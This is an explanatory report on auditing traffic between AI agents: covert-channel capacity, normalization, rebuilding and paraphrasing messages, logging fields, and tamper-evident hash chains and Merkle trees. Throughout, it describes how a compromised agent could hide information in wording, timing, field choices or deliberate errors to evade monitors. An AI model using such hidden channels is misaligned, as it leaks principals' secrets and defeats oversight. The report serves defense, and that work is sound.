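| Structured order | 64 | 6 bits | 150,000 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 200-word note | 2<sup>200</sup> | 200 bits | 5,000,000 bits | 58 bits |

At eight bits per character and six characters per word, the structured orders have room for about 3,100 words of hidden text a day and the notes for about 104,000. Adding a free-text field to the structured order quickly reduces its advantage. An 11-word remark, at the same one bit per word, raises an order's limit from 6 bits to 17.

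Nobody can count every acceptable way to write a paragraph, so for prose the alternative is to measure how much hidden information gets through. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' outgoing traffic and reports how much still gets through when its developers attack it with a collection of programs that hide information. This is more informative than a claim that the monitor "blocks steganography", but it covers only the attacks they tried.

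### How many bits are too many

Computer security researchers faced this question decades ago with covert channels, paths through a computer that can carry information in violation of its security policy. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, from a US standard of the 1980s, treats rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommends being able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. The structured pump orders, at 1.7 bits per second, would slightly exceed the 1 bit per second limit, and the notes would far exceed it.

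A 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government security manuals, questions these limits with two examples. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Each image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so 18 images leak in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes. The guide accepts 10,000 bits per second for the image system but suggests a limit of 0.002 for the key system.

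The pump buyer's secret price limit takes even fewer bits to send than a key. If the supplier already knows that the limit is a whole number of euros from 33 to 48, there are 16 possibilities, so 4 bits are enough to identify it. A single structured order can carry that many. Schroeder de Witt makes the more general point that limiting the number of bits limits the harm only if the sender doesn't choose the most damaging fact, or if the capacity is too small to hold that fact. One bit may be enough to reveal a diagnosis or a yes-or-no decision on a merger.

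SC-31, a control in the security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, still calls for organizations to search for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. But the control is not in NIST's baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so many organizations never make the estimate.

### Taking choices away from the sender

The simplest defense is to remove optional fields. If the warehouse assigns the delivery slot and the pump model determines the packing, the agent has no choices to make in the order, and the limit on hidden information drops from 6 bits to zero. But the buyer's agent can then no longer ask for Tuesday because the crane is free that day. A compromise is to let the agent list all the slots it would accept and have a fixed rule pick one. The list then needs checking, because an agent that can rule out slots without a reason can hide information in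 which slots it lists.

A format should also allow only one way to write each value. For example, "14 May 2027" and "2027-05-14" are the same date, so a program can convert every date to one form. It can also put the fields in a fixed sequence and delete extra spaces. These changes remove nothing that the buyer or supplier needs.

Network engineers developed this idea for internet traffic. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, built a "traffic normalizer", a program that sits in the path of incoming data and rewrites anything ambiguous before a security monitor sees it, to stop attackers from exploiting the ambiguity. In the section *A Systematic Approach*, they ask of each field in an internet packet's header which values are possible, how an attacker might use them, and what would break if the normalizer changed them. They recommend normalizing everything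 they can normalize correctly, even against unlikely attacks, because this may also stop an attack nobody has thought of. The program handled 100,000 packets per second on the hardware of the time.

Normalization can break things that work. For example, one field limits how many steps a packet may travel. Raising it to a large value removes an ambiguity but disables traceroute, a common tool for finding network faults. According to *Normalization Tradeoffs*, another part of the paper, a normalizer can also do little to stop covert channels if attackers control the machines at both ends.

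Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, are more optimistic about structured data. They explain that a warden can add noise to an image without anyone minding, but that noise may make a network packet useless. However, a packet's fields have exact published meanings, so a warden knows which details the receiver needs and can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in the rest. The same applies to orders in FIX or ISO 20022. Random changes would also damage a free-text note, but no specification lists the details that matter in it.

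### Rebuilding the message

A stricter method is to have a trusted program read the fields the receiver needs, write a new message from them, and discard the original. In Pandey and colleagues' routing task, the program looked for the route in the sender's text and passed on one of 16 fixed strings, or the word REJECT if it found no route. The receiver made the same decision as before in all 57,344 comparisons, and the decoder's success rate at recovering the private fact fell from 100% to 49.95%, about chance.

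The sender could still leak information by giving a wrong route on purpose. About 1.4% of its routes were wrong. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in their setup, the number of bits each message could reveal about the private fact is at most twice the error rate, or about 0.028 bits here. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. To leak more, the sender would have to make more mistakes, which the firm would notice. But at the same rate, 25,000 messages a day, each with a new secret, could reveal up to 700 bits a day.

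The proof assumes that the private fact is unrelated to the correct route. In a real firm, a customer's diagnosis may well affect which department gets the case, and then even an honest message reveals something about the diagnosis. The method also does not suit a receiver that needs free text. For the pump order, the program could rebuild the quantity, price and date, but would have to drop the sentence about the 80 refurbished pumps or send it to a person.

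Even after a message is rebuilt or normalized, its meaning is still the agent's choice. If two delivery plans are equally good, rules about spelling and field order can't stop an agent from choosing one for a hidden reason. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes this as the point where defenses based on syntax stop improving. Tailor's system accepts a message only if it has the right fields in their standard form and is consistent with the earlier record. The system uses public random numbers to settle ties between equally good options, and a cryptographic proof can show that the sender followed the rules. With a full proof for every message, the median delay was 27.5 seconds per message, which would add about 18 minutes to a pump order of 40 messages sent one after another. Proving only a sample of messages cut the delay for the others to about a third of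 a millisecond.

For ordinary prose, a firm can instead check the randomness in the model's writing. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers that software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the firm fixes the seed, a second, trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same tokens. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use this method against an attacker who controls a server and hides a stolen copy of the model in its answers. Small differences between computers make the comparison inexact, but for a model with 30 billion parameters the check reduced the attacker's usable capacity to less than 0.5%. The researchers estimate that a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days.

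The check shows that the text came from the right model and seed. It doesn't catch a leak that the model itself produces, because the trusted computer will reproduce the leak token for token.

### When rewording damages the meaning

If a message has to be prose, an independent model can reword it before the receiver sees it, to disrupt any information hidden in the wording. Wartime censors did this by hand. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original word choice had carried a hidden message.

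Rewording a message replaces the sender's choice of words but has to keep the meaning, so it also keeps anything the sender hid in the meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tests two sets of instructions for a model that rewords summaries of people's finances and employment. A second model then used the summaries to accept or reject each person. The stronger instructions disrupted more hidden channels but also made the summaries longer and vaguer. Rewording often lost details such as high expenses or negative cash flow, so the second model accepted too many people. Its decisions got worse even on 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them.

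The same could easily happen to the pump order. The buyer's agent writes, "We can live with 80 refurbished ones if they carry the full warranty." A rewording model might turn this into "80 refurbished units under warranty are acceptable", which drops "full" and could leave the buyer with two years less cover. Rewording is most dangerous where exact words create obligations, as in prices, conditions, exceptions and quotations. It can also spoil computer code and glossary terms, because a term like "r7" has no synonym. It is much safer for background explanations, where a small change of emphasis has no legal effect.

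A firm can protect the important parts of a message by moving them into fields and rewording only the rest. It should log both the original and the reworded version, or an auditor may later blame the buyer's agent for a word that the rewording model introduced. The rewording model should also be a different kind of model from the sender, because a copy of the sender may have the same wording habits or the same hidden fault.

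### Timing, seals and secrets

An agent can also hide information in when it sends a message, even if it has no choice about the content. If the log records the second at which a message was sent and the receiver can see it too, the choice of second within a minute can carry log<sub>2</sub> 60, or 5.9 bits, about as much as the two free fields together. A gateway can remove this channel by holding messages and releasing them once a minute, which delays them by 30 seconds on average. That delay is harmless for pumps but unacceptable for share trading. The 1993 guide in *The Rainbow Books* describes a less disruptive option called "fuzzy time", which makes the clock that programs can see less precise and slowed one system by only 5% to 6%. The number of messages can also carry information, so extra messages and repeated attempts need a limit.

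The technical seals that protect a log from forgery can also carry hidden information. Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a sender can use some of the bits that authenticate a message for this purpose, but those bits then stop protecting it. If 20 bits of a 64-bit seal carry hidden information, only 44 still guard against forgery. A firm can avoid this by having its gateway compute the seals with a method that allows only one valid seal for each message.

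After a leak, an investigator may be able to tell from the log that someone used a hidden channel, but not what they sent through it. The 1993 guide points out that a sender can encrypt the information first, which makes it look like noise. The investigator should therefore list everything the sender had access to and assume that any of it may have leaked, up to the capacity of the channel.

That list is shorter if agents are given less information. The buyer's purchasing agent can negotiate without the 40-euro limit. It can ask the budget subagent whether 39 euros is acceptable and get a yes or no, so a compromised purchasing agent has no limit to reveal. It could still find the limit by asking about 39, 40 and 41 in turn, but the buyer's own log would record each question, and a simple program could stop the agent after the second one.

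## Capturing messages and linking them into one history

A program can stop the buyer's purchasing agent at its second question about the price limit only if the log contains both questions and links them to the same order. Many logs would not meet these conditions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging methods cover the work inside a single agent in detail but cover what passes between agents less consistently.

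### Four places to record a message

The survey distinguishes two ways of capturing events. With integrated instrumentation, developers add recording code to the software that runs the agent, so that each model call or tool call produces an entry. With boundary interception, they record traffic from outside as it passes through a tool, a gateway or the operating system. An agent can also write its own account of its work, and whoever receives a message can keep a copy.

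| Where | What the record shows | What it misses | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its stated reasons and what it reports doing | Anything the agent omits or doesn't know | Yes, completely |
| The software that runs the agent | Prompts, memory, tool calls and messages | What other programs do once the agent has started them | Only indirectly, if the agent can't edit the log |
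| A gateway between systems | Every message that crosses it, timed by one clock | Work inside each system, and traffic on other routes | Only through what it sends |
| The receiver | What arrived and what the receiver did next | The sender's reasons, and messages lost on the way | Only through what it sends |

An agent's own account is very easy to collect, but *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that its value as evidence depends on the agent's cooperation. Even an honest agent may not know everything it did. Suppose the supplier's stock subagent runs a script to reserve 500 pumps, and a bug in the script also cancels another customer's reservation. The subagent can report that it ran the script, but not the cancellation it doesn't know about. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's stated reasons at the lowest of five levels of evidence. It calls this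 level "management representation", the auditors' term for what managers say about their own company's accounts.

Engineers call the software around a model the harness. It assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls, and reads and writes the agent's memory, so it is the best place to observe what information the agent had when it acted. TRACE, a research tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), hides its logging code from the agent. It stores the full text sent in each model call, every tool call, and every change to a memory or file. It also records both the model the researcher requested and the model the provider reports, because a model's name may not always refer to the same model.

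The harness should write these records to a store that the agent cannot modify, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who controls what the agent reads could still flood the log with events or steer the agent onto an unrecorded route.

AgentSpy captures events at the operating system level, beneath the harness. It records every program the agent starts, every file it accesses and every host it contacts, even when the agent acts through a script. That could expose the faulty stock script, but a list of files and addresses doesn't show which order a change belonged to. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across the field. Outside observation catches more activity but provides less context, and only a few of the designs they reviewed combine both methods.

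Sometimes only the receiver's record reveals an error. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a trading agent believes it holds 3,000 shares of NVIDIA, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires a firm that claims to log every external action to compare its log, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach. An entry found only in the firm's log may be an action that failed, while one found only in the broker's record is an action the firm didn't log. Even a perfect match can't rule out an action that bypassed both records.

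For the pump order, the supplier could record messages in the harness for detail and at the gateway as a check. If the gateway log contains an order confirmation that the harness log lacks, an agent is probably running outside the instrumented software.

### The fields of a useful entry

An entry for the lorry that the supplier's delivery subagent books could look like this.

| Field | Value | What an auditor can't establish without it |
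|---|---|---|
| Sender | Delivery subagent, run 88 | Which agent acted |
| Receiver | Haulier's booking system | Who was supposed to respond |
| Task | T4 | Which messages belong together |
| Parent task | T3 | Why the task exists |
| Authority | Transport mandate 31, valid when the agent acted | Whether the agent was allowed to act |
| Time | 10:02:25 UTC | What came before and after |
| Content, or its hash | One large lorry, 13 May | What the agent asked for |
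| Outcome | Confirmed, booking 5512 | Whether anything happened |

It is easy to record too little in the content field. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines a document that lists seven minimum audit fields and finds that they include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the buyer's agent made a payment with permission without showing whom it paid.

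Authority can change while a task is running. If the supplier's transport manager withdrew mandate 31 at 10:02:22, the booking three seconds later was unauthorized, even though the subagent had permission when it started. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording the chain of delegation as it stood when the call was made. It also recommends recording the purpose of the call, the rule that allowed or blocked it, and the approval status.

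The history needs entries for actions as well as messages. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats any tool call, approval decision, delegation request or outside effect, such as a changed file, as an action worth recording, and aims to preserve the ordered sequence. When one agent hands work to another, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a short human-readable description of the objective, the two agents and the delegated task. A reviewer can then follow the work without opening the attached data.

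### From the lorry back to the order

With task and parent numbers, an auditor can rebuild the path of the pump order through the supplier's two subagents.

| Time | From | To | Task | Parent | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent | T1 | None: order 0417 | 500 pumps to Hamburg by 14 May |
| 10:02:14 | Supplier's agent | Stock subagent | T2 | T1 | Reserve 500 pumps |
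| 10:02:19 | Supplier's agent | Delivery subagent | T3 | T1 | Deliver 500 pumps to Hamburg |
| 10:02:25 | Delivery subagent | Haulier | T4 | T3 | One large lorry, 13 May |

An auditor who starts with the haulier's bill finds T4, follows its parent to T3 and then to T1, and arrives at order 0417. An auditor who starts with the order can search for tasks whose parent is T1, which finds the reservation and the delivery, and then for tasks whose parent is T3, which finds the lorry. The parent numbers show why the lorry was booked but not who permitted it, because the supplier paid for it under its own mandate and the buyer's manager approved only the purchase.

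If T3's parent number were missing, an auditor tracing the haulier's bill would find a delivery that no customer seems to have ordered, and an auditor searching from T1 would find a reservation but no delivery. Both conclusions would be wrong, but the auditor couldn't tell from the log, because a task with a missing parent number looks just like one that started by itself. The log should therefore explicitly mark tasks that started by themselves, as it does for T1. If the whole entry for T3 were missing, the auditor could still detect the gap, because T4 would refer to a task that isn't in the log.

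Timing is a poor substitute for the missing number. A firm whose agents exchange a million messages a day handles about twelve a second, so around 100 others would have passed between T1 and T3. Software often infers missing information anyway. *Soei* (2026) reviews tools for watching teams of coding agents and lists as one of their gaps that they infer an agent's role from a directory name, with no measurement of how often they are right. Ren and colleagues distinguish between evidence that an agent declared, evidence that someone observed, and evidence that someone inferred. If a program fills in a missing parent, the log should label that link as inferred.

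A chain of parents also omits influences between subagents with the same parent. The delivery subagent may have chosen a large lorry because the stock subagent reported that the 80 refurbished pumps come in bigger crates, yet T3 and T4 contain no link to T2. Recording which information went into which decision would capture these influences, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such links the most resource-intensive part of a log to record and search at scale. A firm might keep them only for decisions above a certain value.

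Somebody has to keep the task numbers consistent across the two firms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives that job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents. That suits a team inside one company, but the buyer and the supplier have no shared orchestration layer, so they would have to agree that each stores the other's task number with its own. The supplier could then keep T2 to T4 private and still produce them in a dispute. Even with shared task numbers, "completed" might mean "shipped" in one log and "received" in the other.

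A firm can test its links by giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened and why, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests. If they fail to trace a haulier's bill to an order in ten jobs out of a hundred, the firm learns of the problem before a customer complains.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Many programmers already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing a request across programs. Its basic unit is the span, which *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) defines by a start time, an end time, a parent and structured tags. When one program calls another, it can pass along identifiers for the whole trace and its current span. The second program then records that span as the parent of its own, much as T4 names T3.

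OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for what agents do. A run of an agent is an "invoke_agent" span, a model call is usually a "chat" span, and a tool call is an "execute_tool" span. The supplier's side of the pump order might produce this tree:

```
invoke_agent      supplier's agent
  chat            read the order
  invoke_agent    stock subagent
    execute_tool  check_warehouse
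  invoke_agent    delivery subagent
    execute_tool  book_lorry
```

The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *agent observability what to track first* describes the same arrangement. The run is the root, model calls and tool calls are beneath it, and each subagent's work is a separate linked record.

The conventions are useful, but they were still labelled experimental in mid-2026, so names may change and an auditor needs to know which version produced a trace. They also leave out much of what an audit requires. Ren and colleagues note that they have no fields for the intent behind an order or the date a piece of market data refers to. *Towards an Agent Operating System* adds that spans don't capture where an agent's reasoning came from or how fresh its memories were. Firms can add their own tags for these, but auditors then face the same problem that brokers' private tags cause in FIX.

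Some habits from ordinary software monitoring also cause trouble. Engineers looking for slow programs often keep only a small sample of traces. At a 1% sampling rate, the supplier would have traces for 250 of a day's 25,000 orders. Monitoring software also tends to count any reply without a technical error as a success, and that would include the message that falsely reports 500 pumps shipped.

Even a full trace may not show where a run went wrong. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Better records should help, since many of the causes lie outside what ordinary traces cover.

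### Memory, summaries and shared files

In a hypothetical case about NVIDIA from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent reads a falsified headline about an upgrade on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 more on day 5. A loss triggers a review on day 9. The messages around the second purchase may not mention the headline, so to find every decision the headline affected, the reviewer needs a record of when the belief entered the agent's memory and each time the agent read it.

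Memories can also lose their restrictions when memory systems merge old entries, as they often do to save space. Shah and Kathrotia report that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on its use. "The supplier may send refurbished pumps for order 0417 only" could become "the supplier may send refurbished pumps", and the buyer's agent might accept refurbished pumps for years. The unauthorized actions in the test stopped when the system labeled each memory with how much authority its source had.

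Summaries cause a similar loss within a single run. When an agent's history grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which these summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. The buyer's manager may insist on the full warranty at the start, and the agent may agree to a shorter one 200 steps later because that instruction is no longer in its prompt. The log still contains the manager's message, so an auditor would probably conclude that the agent ignored it. To show what happened, the harness has to record what each summary kept and dropped. It can also prevent much of this loss by extracting the constraints beforehand and attaching them to every later prompt, which preserved most of them in the same tests.

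Agents can also coordinate through shared files without sending a message. The stock subagent might change the number of crates in a delivery plan that the delivery subagent reads a minute later. Even when an agent does send a message about the file, the message may contain only a link, and the file can change after the receiver reads it. The log therefore needs to record each edit and the hash of the version that each agent read.

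Shah and Kathrotia tested a harness that records transfers like these. In 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults, its records showed the original causes and revealed violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. The basic checks took microseconds, but checking whether a summary preserves the meaning of a constraint is slower because it takes another model call.

### Who approved the task

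Agent logs often omit human approvals too. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag risky kinds of action. An auditor couldn't tell from such logs whether the pump order followed the buyer's 15,000-euro approval rule.

Researchers from universities, civil society and industry found similar gaps in the four most widely used frameworks for building agents, according to Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an opinion article in *MIT Technology Review*. They found no persistent agent identifiers and no record of which people had approved which tasks. The article compares this to a bank whose thousand new employees can access customers' accounts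 but get different badges every day. The summary doesn't name the frameworks or explain how the researchers examined them, so it's hard to tell whether the frameworks can't keep these records or just don't by default.

The article proposes one kind of log for events, such as human decisions and changes to permissions or memory, and another for the agent's reasoning and confidence. The event log is more urgent because studies of trading agents already record reasoning and confidence more often than any of the other kinds of evidence Ren and colleagues ranked. Of the ten kinds, human intervention came eighth and outside records ninth. No study recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

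One difficulty is that older permission systems assume a person is using the computer directly. *HDP* (2026) argues that they can't represent a chain in which a person authorizes an agent, which then authorizes a subagent. A complete record would connect the lorry, through every agent in between, to the transport manager who issued mandate 31.

An approval should also cover specific terms. If manager 112 approved 500 pumps at 39 euros each and the buyer's agent placed the order twice, both orders would point to a genuine approval, but the firm would owe 39,000 euros instead of 19,500. Shah and Kathrotia's format counts how many times an agent has used each approval, which would expose the second order. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* acknowledges that no log can show what the manager understood when approving the deal.

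### What it costs to keep everything

The eight fields fit into about 512 bytes if the log stores a hash of the content, which typically takes 32 bytes. A run with a thousand events needs about half a megabyte, and a million such runs need about half a terabyte. At an assumed price of 20 dollars per terabyte a month, storing them costs about 10 dollars a month.

Keeping the messages themselves adds surprisingly little. A message of 100 words takes about 600 bytes, so storing it in full roughly doubles the size of its entry. The prompts take far more space, because a model usually receives the whole history again at every call. If each of n calls adds b bytes, storing the complete prompt every time takes

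b × n(n + 1) / 2

bytes. Suppose a run of a thousand events includes 400 model calls and each adds 4,000 bytes, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The new text comes to 1.6 megabytes, but the complete prompts come to 321.

| What the log keeps | One run | A million runs | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with hashes | 0.5 MB | 0.5 TB | $10 |
| Entries, and each piece of text once | 2.1 MB | 2.1 TB | $42 |
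| Entries, and the complete prompt for every call | 321 MB | 321 TB | $6,420 |

The middle option loses no information if each entry also records what the harness added to or removed from the previous prompt, because an auditor can then rebuild any prompt exactly. Screenshots, audio and backup copies would raise all these figures, but the cost of storing text is a weak reason to keep only hashes.

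Privacy is a better reason to keep the message text out of the main log. Shah and Kathrotia put hashes in the main log and the full text in a separate store with restricted access. They also recommend computing some of the hashes with a secret key. Without one, someone who knew that the buyer's price limit was a whole number from 33 to 48 euros could hash all 16 possibilities and see which one matched.

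Keeping more records doesn't automatically improve accountability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that an exhaustive trace can be unintelligible to users and inaccessible to the people an agent has harmed, while collecting more data about workers and customers than a dispute requires. It argues that evidence must connect an action to the responsible person and to a procedure that can change the result. A complaints office that can look up order 0417 may help a buyer with 80 unwanted refurbished pumps more than additional stored prompts would.

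Other platforms give developers too little history. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that developers on Agentverse, which hosts agents, could see only a rolling window of recent log entries and had no searchable history. If a customer complained a month after delivery, the relevant entries could easily be out of view. Deletion dates also have to account for agents' memories. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any conversation that fed a memory for as long as the memory exists. If the supplier deletes its conversations after 90 days but its agent remembers "r7 as before" for three years, the firm will keep packing pumps to an instruction that nobody can look up.

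## Detecting altered, missing or false records

Someone can still alter a log after it has recorded every message correctly. For example, a supplier's employee might raise the agreed price of pumps from 39 euros to 45. Hashes and digital signatures can expose such a change, but they can't stop the employee from attempting it or reveal that the original entry was false.

### Hashes and signatures

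A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it can reveal changes to a log if whoever alters the log can't also replace the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so it works as a fingerprint of a message. But anyone can compute it, so an employee who changes a price in a message can replace the old hash with the hash of the new text.

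A digital signature uses a pair of keys to make changes to a message detectable. The signer uses a private key, which nobody else has, to compute a code from the message's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message. If the buyer's agent signs its acceptance of 39 euros, the supplier's employee can't produce a valid signature on an acceptance of 45 euros.

A signature identifies only the key, so a thief with the buyer's key can sign as the buyer. The employee can also delete a signed message, or change one of the supplier's own messages and sign it again. Signature methods can also become insecure over time. Two of the three 2026 proposals described below specify elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge, so a firm that keeps logs for decades will eventually have to seal them again with a newer method.

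### A chain of three records

A logging program can make deletions and changes visible by computing each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

h<sub>n</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ record<sub>n</sub>)

The sign ‖ means the program joins the two pieces end to end. Three records from the pump order would form the chain below. The hashes are invented and have four characters instead of 64.

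| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer: we need 500 pumps in Hamburg by 14 May | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Supplier: 39 euros each | 7c1e | b3a0 |
| 3 | Buyer: accepted | b3a0 | 52f9 |

If the employee changes 39 to 45 in record 2, the record's hash becomes, say, e81d. A checking program recomputes the hash, finds that the log still has b3a0 and reports a break. If the employee also corrects record 2's hash, the program reports the break at record 3 instead, because record 3 still contains b3a0. Deleting record 2 leaves record 3 pointing to a hash that no other record has. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls, reports the first break and whether a record number is missing, a link is wrong or a record's content has changed.

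If each record in a chain stores only the hash of the record before it, someone can alter the last record undetected, because no later record stores its hash. They can also delete the last few records, which leaves a shorter chain with no breaks.

An employee who controls the whole chain can hide a change to record 2 by recalculating every hash from that record onwards. Record 2 gets the hash e81d, record 3 stores e81d and gets a new hash, 0d67, and the checking program finds nothing wrong. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format, puts the time for preparing and hashing one record at about 0.11 milliseconds, so redoing a million later records would take less than two minutes.

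The supplier can rule this out by putting the latest hash where the employee can't change it. If it sent 52f9 to the buyer on the evening of the sale, that hash won't match the rewritten chain, which ends in 0d67. The buyer stores only 32 bytes and learns practically nothing about the supplier's other records. The hash could also go to a public timestamp service, or to storage that blocks overwriting. The protection depends on who controls the place where the hash is kept. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which uses a blockchain, points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain does not remove the need to trust the operator.

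Records can be altered without detection until the supplier publishes the next hash. If it publishes at midnight, an employee can rewrite everything logged since the previous midnight at six in the evening. Publishing after every record is slow, because Sharif estimates that an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. Timestamping a million messages one after another would take between 14 and 56 hours. One timestamp a minute needs only 1,440 requests a day and leaves records unprotected for up to 60 seconds. Someone also has to compare the published hashes with the log periodically, or changes will go unnoticed.

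### Merkle trees

A chain is awkward when the buyer wants to check a single record. To connect the offer of 39 euros to a hash published a million records later, the buyer would need every record in between, including those of other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains at the top, called the root. With the supplier's shipping report as a fourth record, the tree looks like this:

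```
            root
           /    \
        h12      h34
       /   \    /   \
     h1    h2  h3    h4
```

Here h2 is the hash of the offer, and h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. To prove that the offer is in the log, the supplier gives the buyer the offer, h1 and h34. The buyer computes h2 from the offer, then h12, then the root. If the result equals the published root, the buyer knows the offer was among the records without having seen the other three.

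Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million records the number is

log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9

or 20 hashes when rounded up. At 32 bytes each, the proof takes 640 bytes, about as much as a message of 100 words. A billion records would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The best-known use of Merkle trees in logs protects websites. A secure site presents a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that a key belongs to a web address. An authority can issue one to an impostor by mistake, so public logs record certificates, and the owner of an address can search them for any it never requested. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe how these logs work and note that the same mechanism could hold any kind of data. The logs put one byte in front of each record and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes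 before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to signed statements in general. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it on its standards track in June 2026. The document compares registering a statement to having it notarized. The log checks who signed the statement, adds it and returns a receipt, which anyone with the log's public key can verify later without contacting the log. If the content is confidential, the statement can contain a hash of the content instead.

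### Proof that a log has only grown

A proof like the buyer's is called an inclusion proof. It shows that a record belongs to a log with a particular root, but not whether the log has changed since that root was computed. Suppose the buyer receives an inclusion proof for the offer on Monday, and on Tuesday the supplier replaces the log with one in which the price is 45 euros. The buyer's proof still matches Monday's root, so checking it again doesn't reveal the change.

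The buyer also needs a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that connects Monday's root to Tuesday's. It shows that Tuesday's log begins with exactly the records that Monday's contained, in the same order. The supplier can't produce one for the replaced log. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, the proof for a log that grows from four entries to seven contains one hash, because the old entries form a complete branch of the new tree. If the log grows from three entries to seven, the proof contains four. A proof for a log of a million entries contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

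A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two logs, such as one that shows the buyer an offer of 39 euros and another that shows a tax inspector an offer of 45. Each log has its own roots and passes every inclusion and consistency test, so neither reader notices anything. This is called a split view, or equivocation. Laurie and colleagues concede that it defeats their auditing mechanisms and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

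The buyer and the inspector would discover the fraud if they compared roots for the same number of entries. Since they may never meet, a witness can do this for them. A witness is an outside party that signs a root only after checking that it extends the last root it signed, and an honest one will not sign two different roots for logs of the same size. If the buyer and the inspector both require the same witness's signature, the supplier can't show them different histories unless the witness colludes with the supplier.

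### Three drafts for agents

Three proposals from 2026 apply these tools to agents. All are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which expire within six months unless the author updates them. The IETF's pages list no publication stream for any of them.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also titled Agent Auditing Architecture, covers whole chains of agents. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* specifies the records of a single agent's session. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, or AGTP-LOG (Hood, 2026), describes a log for agents that use the Agent Transfer Protocol, which is itself still a draft.

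| | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Sharif | Hood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The user's system, the agent and outside services, each about itself | The agent, or preferably a separate gateway where more trust is needed | The platform that issues the agent's identity |
| Who signs | A separate auditing service | Optional: the agent or the gateway | The same platform |
| Who can verify | An auditor with access to the records and the log | Anyone with the file, and the public key if there are signatures | Anyone with the agent's identifier and the log's address |
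| What it leaves out | Final formats; services that refuse to record | The text of messages | Messages and actions; rules for witnesses |
| Status in December 2026 | Version 01; expires 11 March 2027 | Version 01; expires 19 February 2027 | Version 02; expired 27 November 2026 |

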